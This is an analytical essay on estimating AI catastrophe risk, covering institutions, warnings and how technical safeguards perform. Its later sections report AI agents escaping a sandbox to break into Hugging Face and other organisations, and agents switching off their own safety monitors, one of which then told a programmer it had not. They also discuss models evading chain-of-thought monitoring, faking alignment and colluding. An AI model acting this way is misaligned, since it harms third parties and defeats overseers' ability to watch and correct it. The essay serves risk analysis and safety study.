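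Suppose that without a safety measure, failure is certain and kills 20,000 people. With the measure, any failure comes later and kills 100,000. If failure is still certain, the measure adds 80,000 deaths. If the measure lowers the chance of failure to 10%, expected deaths fall to 10,000, half as many as without it. The break-even chance is 20%, because failure is then a fifth as likely but kills five times as many people. When failure isn't certain, whether the measure reduces expected deaths depends on how much it lowers the chance of failure and how much it increases the harm.

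Failure is eventually certain if its yearly chance never falls. At 10% a year, the chance of a failure within 50 years is 99.5%. But if the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds about 19%.

Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that safety will improve faster than danger "Optimistic Optimism" and give three reasons to doubt it. The first, *bottlenecking*, is that safety measures depend on people and equipment that sometimes fail. The second, the *perfection barrier*, is that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage requires no precision. The third, *equilibrium fluctuation*, is that even if AI helps safety keep pace with danger, safety may lapse temporarily, and one lapse may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

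These are good reasons not to expect perfect safety, but the first premise requires near-certain failure. Fallible people can build a very reliable system from several barriers, provided the barriers don't fail together. Even a failure that is certain to happen eventually may be far in the future. At a constant chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the average wait is 10,000 years, and that delay would be very valuable even if the eventual disaster were larger.

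The argument also depends on how failure is defined. If every harmful malfunction counted, a failure would be practically certain, but the first one would be little evidence of the risk of catastrophe. A threshold of 10,000 deaths makes a failure serious enough for the argument, but also makes it less obvious that one is inevitable.

Harm probably grows with capability on average, since a more capable system can do more things, including harmful ones. But harm also depends on exposure. A powerful system in an isolated laboratory might do less damage than a weaker one that controls a power grid. Harm may also have a limit, because once a failure would kill everyone, further capability cannot increase the number of deaths, though Cappelen and colleagues note that an AI could do things worse than killing people.

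The second reply they consider is *mitigation*, which means reducing the damage from a failure, like placing a net under the climber. They accept that ordinary mitigation can be valuable, but doubt that it can keep up with increasingly powerful systems. They also argue that it could backfire by making the date of failure more variable. For example, if harm grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 causes 100 units of harm. Equal chances of failure in years 5 and 15 give an average of (25 + 225)/2, or 125 units, even though the average date is the same. Mitigation would backfire in this way only if it spread out the dates and did not reduce the harm enough to compensate.

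Another problem with the second premise is that its assessment of the whole future is based only on the first failure. AI development might continue after an accident, whereas a fall ends the climb. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, because it now hits the town, but reduces total deaths by 2,000.

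They call such replies *Holism* and answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway. For instance, a superintelligent AI might ignore humanity. That is fair, but the same uncertainty also makes a failure that kills 10,000 people less certain, which weakens their first premise.

According to another form of Holism, people could learn more from a larger first failure. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. This response works if each climb starts from the ground. But developers who keep their models and computers after an accident would start the next climb near where they stopped, so a small early failure might protect people very little. A third form assumes that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a dangerous gamble.

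Some safety measures might make AI more powerful before it fails, by preventing accidents that would have stopped development or by making AI seem safe enough to attract more investment. Others would do the opposite. A commenter in the same online discussion objected that the paper overlooks pausing development, a safety measure that directly limits AI's power. Cappelen and colleagues do mention bans on some AI research as a possible implication of their argument. Their objection to safety measures is therefore stronger against those that allow development to continue than against those that stop it.

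Both conditions for risk compensation plausibly apply to AI. Developers can see how their safeguards perform in tests, and they can profit from releasing more capable systems, especially when they face competitors. Releasing those systems is therefore likely to offset some of the safeguards' benefit. This argument doesn't show how large the offset would be, but the evidence from levees and cars suggests that it can be partial.

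### Putting behaviour into the estimate

An analyst can include the response to a barrier as a separate change in exposure. If q is the chance that the hazard gets past the barriers and E is the exposure, then

risk with the barrier / risk without it = (q_with / q_without) × (E_with / E_without)

Suppose a levee stops four floods in five, all floods are equally damaging, and the levee makes the property behind it 1.5 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 times what it would be without the levee, a reduction of 70%. Exposure in this example is the value of the property. For drivers it is how often they crash, and for AI it includes how capable the systems are and how widely people use them.

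The two factors need different evidence. Engineers can test how high a flood the levee withstands, but estimating how much building it encourages requires a comparison with similar land that has no levee. The levee also works as soon as it is finished, while the houses behind it may take decades to appear. An analyst who combined the two factors into one figure and called the levee 70% effective would underrate the same levee in a town that bans new building behind it.

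Past losses often reflect both factors already, just as the loss records from Florida's building code reflect how the owners of stronger houses behaved. An analyst who takes the 70% from such records should therefore not adjust it again for growth. The 70% is correct for the average loss, but a flood that gets past the levee will destroy 1.5 times as much property, which the analyst can see only from the separate figure for exposure.

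## Whether advanced AI can expect comparable institutions

Estimates of AI catastrophe that start from past inventions depend heavily on s, the chance that people will build barriers as good as the old ones in time. The usual reason for thinking that s is high is an argument from analogy:

1. Dangerous technologies have acquired codes, inspectors and emergency services.
2. These institutions came soon enough to prevent the worst.
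3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. Estimates of AI catastrophe should therefore credit AI with similar institutions.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it is unclear how much credit a risk estimate should give to future safeguards, because institutions vary in strength. Florida enforced its building code, while Haiti had no effective code. AI could also get only some of these institutions, such as good inspectors but no equivalent of a fire service.

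### How older technologies got their rules

Societies tend to build institutions to regulate dangerous technologies, usually after people have died. In 1911, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers, and the state passed stricter factory laws over the next few years. Boilers had exploded on American steamboats for decades before Congress set up an effective inspection service in 1852.

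The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that competing companies in industries such as steamboats, meatpacking, mining and early aviation often cut corners on safety, because others paid for the accidents and customers and workers could rarely judge the danger. The race to cut corners ended once regulation made companies bear the cost, through inspections, liability or certification.

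They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a cautious safety culture, leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla's case is still open. Four companies are too few to show that safety caused success, but the explanation is plausible because regulators could see the crashes and knew which company's cars had caused them.

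Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media turned out differently. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. The analogy with transport therefore works best for AI accidents that people can see and trace to a company. It also weakens as the possible harm grows, because no company can pay for a global catastrophe. They acknowledge that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company had already brought down civilisation.

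AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects events that raised concern about a technology, along with the policies that followed.

| Event | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study, 1972 | Doctors left hundreds of men untreated | A 1974 law that led to review boards for research on people |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Further tightening of nuclear safety rules |
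| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | More skin cancer | A 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Catastrophic locally | Treaties on early notification and assistance after nuclear accidents |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Severe local pollution | A 1990 American law that phased in double hulls for tankers |
| Suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory | Millions of deaths in the pandemic | No significant policy change |

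Three Mile Island and the ozone hole are the most encouraging cases. The reactor accident caused no measurable harm to anyone and led to stronger safety rules. Scientists had predicted the damage to the ozone layer, and governments around the world agreed on a remedy within two years of the hole's discovery.

The list cannot show how often warnings work, because it mostly contains events that activists managed to use. Some of those events also led to rules about something else. In the late 1990s, mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops, though neither had much to do with the crops. A warning is also only useful once people hear of it. The Tuskegee study went on for decades before the public learned that the men were not getting treatment.

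### Soon enough for what?

Whether these institutions came in time depends on how much harm a single accident could do. A steamboat explosion could kill everyone on board but not destroy the country, so rules that came decades late still prevented most of the deaths that would have followed without them.

Suppose society needs k survivable accidents before it builds effective barriers, and each serious accident has a chance c of being the catastrophe itself. The chance that the barriers come first is

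s = (1 − c)ᵏ

| Chance that a serious accident is the catastrophe | One warning needed | Three needed | Ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

If "catastrophe" means the loss of a large part of humanity, steamboats, factories and oil tankers belong above the top row, where society can learn slowly without a catastrophe. Their history is good evidence that people eventually respond to accidents, but it is almost no evidence about the lower rows. Disagreements about AI are largely about which row it belongs in.

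The formula is crude because it treats c as constant and assumes that people learn only from accidents, though they also learn from tests and theory. It also assumes that the lessons of small accidents apply to large ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI catastrophe has no useful reference class, so past breakthroughs and disasters can offer only qualitative insights. If they are right, optimists can't use past cases to justify dividing a probability of catastrophe by ten on the grounds that institutions will respond.

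### Only one attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest case against relying on survivable warnings. They argue that developers must *align* an AI, or make it pursue the goals they intend, before it is powerful enough to kill everyone. Methods that worked on weaker systems must then keep working on one that could take over, because if they fail, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

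*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* contrasts failures that people can observe and learn from with a failure that "kills the observer". Gradual progress does not remove this difference, because even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, one of them will be the first that could cause the second kind of failure.

The argument holds even if AI gives some warnings, provided people learn too little from them. An AI that cannot take over has nothing to gain from trying, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI that could take over would behave. Suppose a safe model has a 99% chance of passing its tests and a dangerous one that conceals its aims has a 95% chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should be only 51% confident that a model is safe after it passes.

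*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes two replies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must get alignment right the first time it is critical with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before then. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. Sam Marks, another researcher, adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch them and improve their methods.

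An AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success if it expected more powerful rivals to replace it soon, and a failed attempt would be a clear warning.

*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They do it by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. The space programme could rely on that similarity because the Moon's gravity did not change according to whether a flight was a test. But an AI that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each.

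Christiano's distinction is sound, and it shows that having one attempt, though it makes failure permanent, is not by itself a reason to expect failure. The likelihood of failure depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over, which nobody has measured for systems that do not yet exist. Lawfare's review of the book likewise considers its central thesis unproven. One of the three questions the review finds unsettled is what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

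There have already been some survivable warnings about AI, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, so it is hard to argue that the first serious failure will be unrecoverable. But the number of warnings matters less than whether people act on them and whether the fixes still work on much stronger systems.

### Time to respond

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will have time to adapt because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. A system has to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk at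 the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and says of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both points, arguing that advanced AI would spread quickly once it existed and that AI progress has no strict speed limits. It also objects to delaying preparation until a risk is immediate.

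Slow adoption would help most against accidents in places such as hospitals and power stations, where managers can refuse a system they do not trust. It would help less against misuse. In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can cause harm without going through an organisation's slow adoption process. Slow adoption also would not help if a system escaped from its developer before anyone else had adopted it.

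Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and stop them. They stress that neither quantity has an agreed unit. They also warn against reading too much into the direction of the gap. A growing gap may still leave a safe margin, while a constant one may already be unsafe.

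Speed matters because a hazard can grow while regulators prepare a rule. If a rule takes three years to prepare, a hazard that grows by 10% a year will be about 1.3 times as large when the rule arrives, and one that doubles every year will be eight times as large. Earthquakes do not grow, so a building code that took ten years to write can still protect people for decades. Regulators can partly solve this problem by writing rules for future systems in advance, but they then lack the experience that made the older codes good.

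### Hazards that adapt

A sprinkler's past failure rate is useful partly because fires don't adapt to sprinklers, whereas people who want to misuse AI can learn to get around its safeguards. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, and an attacker can try 100 different approaches undetected. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An analyst who used the 1% failure rate from ordinary tests would greatly underestimate the risk.

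Companies can also adapt to inspection. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, so the cars passed. When American regulators exposed this in 2015, they said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. With AI, both the developer and the system itself could, in principle, behave differently during an inspection.

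Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, and AI can help them detect deception. They also want most defences to lie outside the model. Email filters, for example, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is computer security. The internet produced new kinds of attack, including worms that spread by themselves and did billions of dollars of damage. They recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they know their own systems best.

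This is good evidence that barriers can keep up with an intelligent opponent. But the defenders learned from many attacks, none of which came close to destroying society, so computer security also belongs near the top row of the table. Its record justifies giving institutions much more credit for protecting against frequent, moderate attacks than against one very large attack.

### Rules across borders

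The effects of an AI catastrophe could cross borders, so the country with the weakest rules might determine everyone's risk, whereas Haiti's lack of an effective building code did not make houses in Chile weaker. If ten countries had developers capable of causing such a catastrophe, and each country's rules had an independent 5% chance of failing to prevent it, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

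Narayanan and Kapoor expect less trouble than this because they think most accidents with AI applications would do their damage locally, which would give governments good reason to regulate AI to protect their own citizens. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, since a country that ran its reactors carelessly would suffer most of the harm itself. Their analysis leaves out military AI. Chernobyl is a partial exception, since its fallout spread across Europe, and an AI that copied itself to computers abroad would be a larger one.

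Stopping the spread of dangerous AI would be harder than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain and gives inspectors something physical to look for. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rivals can match the leading models within months. They accept that export controls on chips can help a country keep its lead, but they don't accept that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for long.

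They therefore prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals and power grid operators can fix flaws in their software. These measures work wherever the attack comes from and don't require agreement with other governments.

People still have to build these barriers, though, which is a difficulty for the argument from analogy. Kapoor and Narayanan describe American policy on resilience so far as underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. The leading advocates of this approach therefore do not treat s as close to 1. They think governments could build the barriers but are not yet doing enough.

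### What the two camps expect of society

Some forecasters expect society to respond well. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree about AI risk. In spring 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

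The gap was not due to misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both thought it about 90% likely by 2100 that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields. They differed on four other matters:

- how long it would take for AI to far exceed human abilities in every relevant field
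- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how adequately society would respond to the danger

The two estimates differ by a factor of 167. If society's response were the only difference, sceptics would have to believe that it prevents 99.4% of the catastrophes the concerned group expects. If the four differences mattered equally, each would account for a factor of about 3.6. The concerned group might, for example, expect society's response to fail 72% of the time, and the sceptics 20%. These figures are only illustrative, because FRI did not measure how much each difference contributed. But they show that the two groups' estimates could differ this much without either group having an extreme view of institutions.

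The four differences are also connected. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Someone who expects four more centuries can reasonably expect better institutions, so the sceptics' confidence in society may partly come from their belief that AI will develop slowly. When FRI asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

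Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. Yet when FRI asked how much an American law requiring tests before deployment would change the risk, the median answer in both groups was no change. Participants spent at most ten minutes on that question, so their answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that participants gave more weight to how seriously society took the danger than to whether a particular rule existed.

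Neither camp's number measures s. FRI recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap partly reflects who took part. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a couple of years. They may well be better than most people at judging how governments usually behave, but nobody has been able to test their judgment of how governments would respond to a new technology that threatens everyone.

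### Codes and inspectors for AI

An institution's record is better evidence of safety than its existence. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a seal failed in cold weather. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had warned about them six months earlier and argued against the launch the night before. NASA had people with the authority to assess that advice, but they pressured the company's managers, who overruled their own engineers. Managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA's engineers estimated it at about one in 100.

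Price thought AI's position in 2023 was worse in one respect, because AI did not yet have institutions with that responsibility, though it now has some.

| Measure | Who can enforce it | Credit in an estimate for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union rules for general-purpose AI models | The European Commission, since August 2026 | Some, depending on how the Commission uses its powers |
| Illinois's audit requirement | The state, from 2028 | None for the audits, and little for early preparation |
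| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Only for precautions that companies demonstrably take |

The EU's powers come closest to those of a building inspectorate, since the Commission can demand information and impose fines, but they are very new. A developer that expects a fine may work more carefully, so Sklet would call these powers a risk influencing factor. They become a barrier in the stricter sense only when officials find a dangerous model and stop its use. An analyst has almost no record from which to estimate how often officials would find one in time, so any failure rate is a guess.

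Illinois's audits could add independent evidence, but their value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. Türkiye let contractors choose their own building inspectors until 2019, and the same conflict of interest could affect the outside auditors that the White House accord provides for. Companies can also ignore the accord without breaking the law.

A bill or a signature can still be an early sign of a real institution. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American state legislatures considered 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. They add that laws already on the books cover AI in most high-risk industries, so counting only new AI laws misses some protection. Aviation regulators, for example, have held AI to their existing standards. Such rules mainly govern how people use AI and would do less about a system that became dangerous while its developer was still testing it.

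### Stopping work

Inspectors can halt work on a dangerous building, and nuclear regulators can shut down a reactor. So far, AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to stop. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in summer 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and paused more work in September after further incidents. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

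These pauses are a reason for optimism. Both companies gave up time in a close race, which many people had expected no developer to do. The pauses also show that developers can pause quickly, without waiting for a law.

The known pauses do not show how often developers fail to pause when they should, because outsiders see only the occasions when a company stopped. If a developer ought to pause ten times and does so four times, the public record contains the four pauses and none of the six failures. The known pauses also followed incidents, so they guard against the next accident but are of little use if the first accident is the catastrophe.

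Developers are most tempted to skip tests when the race is closest. A promise made in advance to pause would help with that, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company could reply that stopping alone achieves little if a less careful rival carries on. That may be true, but it leaves no commitment to pause in a close race.

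Nuclear engineers would call close competition a common cause of failure, because if every leading developer had a similar policy, they would all fail to pause in the same circumstances. A regulator with the power to stop all of them at once would not have that weakness, at least within its own borders.

### Emergency plans

A fire service has its engines, hydrants and chain of command in place before a fire starts. To respond to an AI that has escaped its developers' control, governments would need ways to detect it, someone with the authority to disconnect computers, and a plan for keeping hospitals and power grids running in the meantime.

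The research organisation RAND has rehearsed a loss of control over AI in war games. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) quote its conclusion that governments and others "lack a common framework to analyse and respond" to such an event. Without a common framework, a plan in a single ministry may not help much. Los Angeles had plenty of emergency services during the January 2025 wildfires, but unclear authority over evacuation orders was one of their weaknesses.

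Carpenter and colleagues propose preparing for unprecedented AI disasters with an exercise like one the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires most insurers that cover terrorism to estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 version combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

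This exercise would be cheap, and it could reveal that many companies depend on the same few data centres. But estimating the cost of a disaster doesn't enable anyone to stop one, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes to check their figures against. The paper says that AI disasters could be much larger than most terrorist attacks and could set off further disasters. Completing the exercise would therefore justify lowering a risk estimate only slightly until governments had acted on the results.

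Responders also can't act until they know what has happened. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a treaty for the early notification of nuclear accidents. Australian authorities learned of a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, only after a delay, which shows why AI needs something similar.

Suppose an escaped AI can be contained only in the first five days after its escape, and a government needs two days to organise its response. If the developer takes one day to notice the escape and one more to report it, the government is ready with a day to spare. If the report takes a week, the response comes too late, however good the government's plan is. An estimate should therefore include the benefit of an emergency plan only for the share of incidents that responders would hear about in time.

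## How AI safeguards have performed and what estimates may credit

In summer 2026, one AI developer took nine days to link a break-in at another company to its own systems, and a second took about three months to discover three break-ins by its models. These cases are part of the first substantial public record of how technical safeguards perform on capable AI systems. So far, the record describes many failures but includes almost no figures for how often safeguards fail.

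### The barriers in use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes four layers of defence: aligning the model, isolating it, blocking dangerous uses and monitoring its behaviour.

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to behave as they want. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer more often. *Refusal*, when the model declines a dangerous request, is one result of this training, so an analyst should not credit training and refusal as separate safeguards. *Filters*, or classifiers, are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. *Isolation* means running the model in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the internet and other systems. *Monitoring* means that people or other programs watch what the model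 does and raise an alarm. Some monitors also read the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it acts.

### Ten techniques or one

Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether different ways of aligning a model would fail under the same conditions. Suppose a developer uses ten techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. All ten would fail once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, because nine of the techniques would then add no protection.

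If even a small fraction of failures have a shared cause, the estimate that assumes independence is far too low. When a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that disables all ten, the formula for the backup pumps gives a chance of total failure of about 1%, a hundred million times the independent estimate.

Dung and Mai checked seven safety techniques against seven general ways such techniques can fail. Three fit easily into the way companies already train models: feedback from people, feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In *debate*, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, and their combined work is used to train a stronger AI.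 *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

| Condition that could defeat a technique | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The safe method costs too much, so developers skip it | 2 | 1 |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
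| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | 6 | 0 |

The counts come from their summary table. In the text, they also consider iterated amplification vulnerable to deception and collusion, and including it would raise each of those two counts by one.

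The three techniques that fit current practice share five of the seven weaknesses, so counting them as three independent barriers would be a serious mistake. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair, because the only weakness they clearly share is the last one in the table. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading model that had used debate, and nobody had shown that the two techniques work together.

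Dung and Mai call their conclusions tentative. The table lists where a technique might fail but not how likely that is, so an analyst can't calculate a correlation from it. It also covers only methods that shape the model itself. They consider isolation and monitoring promising additions because these could fail for quite different reasons.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws while working as *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own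 network.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains which safeguards were in place.

| Barrier | How it performed |
|---|---|
| Training | Some agents declined to take part, but hundreds joined in |
| Filters and other safeguards for released products | Absent from this test |
| Isolation | Failed, although OpenAI had tested it beforehand |
| Monitoring of the chain of thought | Not running on this test |
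| Security alerts and the staff who respond | An alert on 27 June did not stop the test, and the next useful one came after the breach |

In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. After the alert on 27 June, the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July and removed some of the agents' access, but the people leading the investigation did not know how significant the earlier signs were, and testing resumed.

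The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July but did not know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the breach. That was nine days after the breach and about eight weeks after staff had seen the first signs.

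The June alert shows why HSE counts an alarm and the person who responds as one barrier. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of dangerous cases, and staff stop the model after half of those alarms. The barrier then fails 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%, of the time. A monitor that caught 99% would lower the failure rate only to 50.5%. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and that rule may help more than a better monitor would.

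OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the test when they ran with the instructions and software of the released ChatGPT. Both results come from OpenAI itself. Before this analysis, it had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar incident.

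If these results are roughly right, the main problem was that good barriers were not running. Similarly, most sprinklers that did not operate in a fire were turned off at the time. If dangerous behaviour is equally common in every test, a monitor that covers only 60% of a company's tests, and catches 95% of the dangerous behaviour in those, misses 43% overall.

### One contractor, three developers

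OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything.

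The tests ran in environments built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, so environments that were meant to be offline had internet access. Anthropic had also left out its usual filters and monitoring to measure what the model could do without them, which left the model's training as the only safeguard.

These six runs don't show how well training restrains the models, because Anthropic selected only runs that ended in a break-in. If a model realised that a target was real and stopped in time, its run would not be on the list.

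Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports a similar breach by a Meta model, which Irregular attributed to the same problem. OpenAI's models also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular declined to say whether the flaw affected other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

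Three competitors shared a cause of failure because they had hired the same contractor, Irregular. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, which removes this cause.

Tests without filters are common, though. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off filters for a test in which models went beyond the permitted scope 19 times, including two times by an OpenAI model. An estimate should therefore treat tests and ordinary use separately. Suppose the barriers fail in 1 of every 10,000 risky tasks in ordinary use but in 1 of every 100 during tests, and one risky task in 20 is a test. Tests would then account for 84% of all failures, which an analyst who knew only the released product's safeguards would miss.

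### Monitors that depend on the model

HSE lets an analyst count a barrier only if it is independent of the event it guards against. Some AI monitors don't clearly meet this condition. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 one agent switched off alerts meant for the security team, and three days later another removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. It does not know whether the models were following other instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

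For a risk estimate, why an AI system turns off its monitor matters less than how closely the monitor's failures are tied to the system's behavior. If the system can turn off its monitor, the monitor is most likely to be missing when the system misbehaves. The monitor's failure rate on ordinary tasks would then greatly understate its failure rate on dangerous ones. Running the monitor where the system cannot change it would make its failures less dependent on the system's behavior.

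Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on the model reasoning openly. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. He expects these monitors to lose most of their value where it matters, but accepts that those with access to both reasoning and actions could, for now, still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. An analyst should not apply the older model's detection rate to the new one without checking that it still holds.

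This also makes some encouraging results harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is probably a real improvement, and it helps that the number of tasks is known. But a monitor that caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the other's would also flag the second model half as often, even if both behaved equally badly.

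Tests before release can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built for very long tasks saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Limited use inside the company worked as a barrier here, but only because the failures were small enough to learn from.

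### Failures without a denominator

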